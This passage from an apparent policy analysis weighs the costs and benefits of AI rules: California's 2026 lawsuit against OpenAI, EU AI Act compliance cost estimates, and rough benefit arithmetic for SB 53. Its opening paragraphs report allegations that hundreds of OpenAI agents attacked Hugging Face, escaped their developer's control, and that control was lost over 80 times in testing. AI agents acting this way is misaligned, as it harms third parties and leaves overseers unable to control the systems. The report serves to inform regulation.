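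California investigated the Hugging Face attack without a reporting duty. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation announced in August and a subpoena in late September. The state sued on 16 November. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

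According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. The state also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were escaping, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI responds that it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it.

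This case gives opponents of new AI laws some support, because the state could sue a frontier developer under general laws. The state also argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising safeguards and then failing to follow its own internal policies. If a court accepts that argument, voluntary promises will have some legal force, at least in California, and companies may respond by keeping their promises or making fewer of them.

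But the lawsuit came four months after the attack, and the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. A regulator with the right to inspect records could have started sooner and seen more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a first step towards that kind of verification. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so California's choices may affect how other states apply theirs.

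### What compliance costs

Cost estimates usually start from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, published with the first draft of the AI Act. Its figures are based on an average high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop, and are meant to cover only work that companies would not have done anyway. The table adds quality management figures from the supporting study, which the Brussels think tank CEPS helped to write.

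| Item | Who pays | One-off or yearly | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements for one system | Developer | Mainly one-off | €6,000–7,000 |
| Verifying compliance for one system | Developer | Mainly one-off | €3,000–7,500 |
| Creating a quality management system from nothing | Developer | One-off | €193,000–330,000 |
| Maintaining the quality management system | Developer | Yearly | €71,400 |
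| Human oversight of one system | Deployer | Yearly | €5,000–8,000 |

The largest cost is for quality management, and it depends heavily on what the company already has. A medical software company with a good quality system might pay for only the first two items, or €9,000 to €14,500 per product. A start-up with one product and no quality system could pay €202,000 to €344,500 at the outset. A larger developer that also had no quality system but spread the cost over 20 products would pay about €19,000 to €31,000 for each, less than a tenth as much. The final Act lets smaller companies use simpler quality systems, so the start-up's actual cost should be lower.

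In 2021, soon after the draft appeared, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, published a much higher cost estimate of €31 billion over five years and up to €400,000 for a small company selling a high-risk system. The estimate relied on figures from the CEPS study, and the CEPS researchers objected that it had misapplied them. Their highest figure, about 17% of development costs, assumed that a company was not already doing any of the required work, and most AI systems would not be high-risk.

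The estimate of €8,000 a year for human oversight looks too low for systems that make many decisions. At €32 an hour, it pays for 250 hours. That would give the retailer's recruiter five minutes for each of her 3,000 CVs, which might be enough. The bank's loan officer would have only 90 seconds for each of 10,000 applications, too little for a proper check. Effective oversight would cost the bank more, unless the officer concentrated on a smaller number of doubtful cases.

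Newer official figures mostly concern savings. The Commission estimated in November 2025 that giving somewhat larger companies the simpler documentation and other concessions already given to small ones would save at least €225 million a year. It expected the whole digital package, which also covers data protection and cybersecurity, to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Neither figure measures the cost of the high-risk duties. Companies' savings also don't benefit society if the paperwork they avoid would have prevented harm.

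In 2025, Will Rinehart, a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, had language models read New York's RAISE bill as a compliance officer would and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates were roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year, or about one full-time employee, and 300 to 1,600 hours a year afterwards. The legislature later narrowed the bill, and no company has published its actual hours. Even ten times the estimated hours would be a small expense for a developer with revenue above $500 million.

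These estimates leave out the cost of delay. A company that postpones a popular model by a month to finish its tests could lose far more in sales than it spends on compliance officers. Whether that loss counts against the duty depends on what the tests find, because the duty is meant to delay models with serious flaws.

### What is known about benefits

No comparable estimate exists for the benefits of these duties. The Commission's 2021 assessment described benefits such as fewer rights violations and greater trust in AI, mostly without putting numbers on them. Preventing a wrongful job loss is difficult to value, and nobody had data on how many such losses the Act would prevent.

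A rough calculation can still show what a duty would have to achieve. Suppose the bank spends €8,000 a year on a loan officer who reviews only the 2,000 borderline applications in the earlier example. She reduces wrong decisions from 500 to 431, so each error avoided costs about €116. That is cheap if an applicant who is wrongly refused loses her home. If she reviewed all 10,000 files with the same accuracy, the bank would spend the same €8,000 and make more wrong decisions than it would without her.

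For frontier models, the benefit would come mainly from preventing rare disasters. If ten developers each spent $1 million a year complying with SB 53, the law would cover that $10 million cost by reducing the yearly chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by one percentage point, or of a $10 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Reductions of that size are plausible, but they are too small to observe in one year, or probably in ten.

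SB 53 is also meant to produce evidence for later laws, and that benefit could arrive much sooner. It produced some in its first year, since outsiders can now compare OpenAI's models with the framework the company published. But the most informative incident fell below the reporting threshold, and the state is now in court with the company that knows most about it.

The EU's postponed duties cannot have had much direct effect on harm, because no hiring tool or credit model has had to meet them yet. Some companies probably improved their systems to prepare for the original August 2026 deadline, but without data from before they started, researchers would struggle to distinguish those improvements from ordinary product development. The companies that prepared on time have already paid many of the one-off costs, while competitors that waited have until December 2027 to comply.
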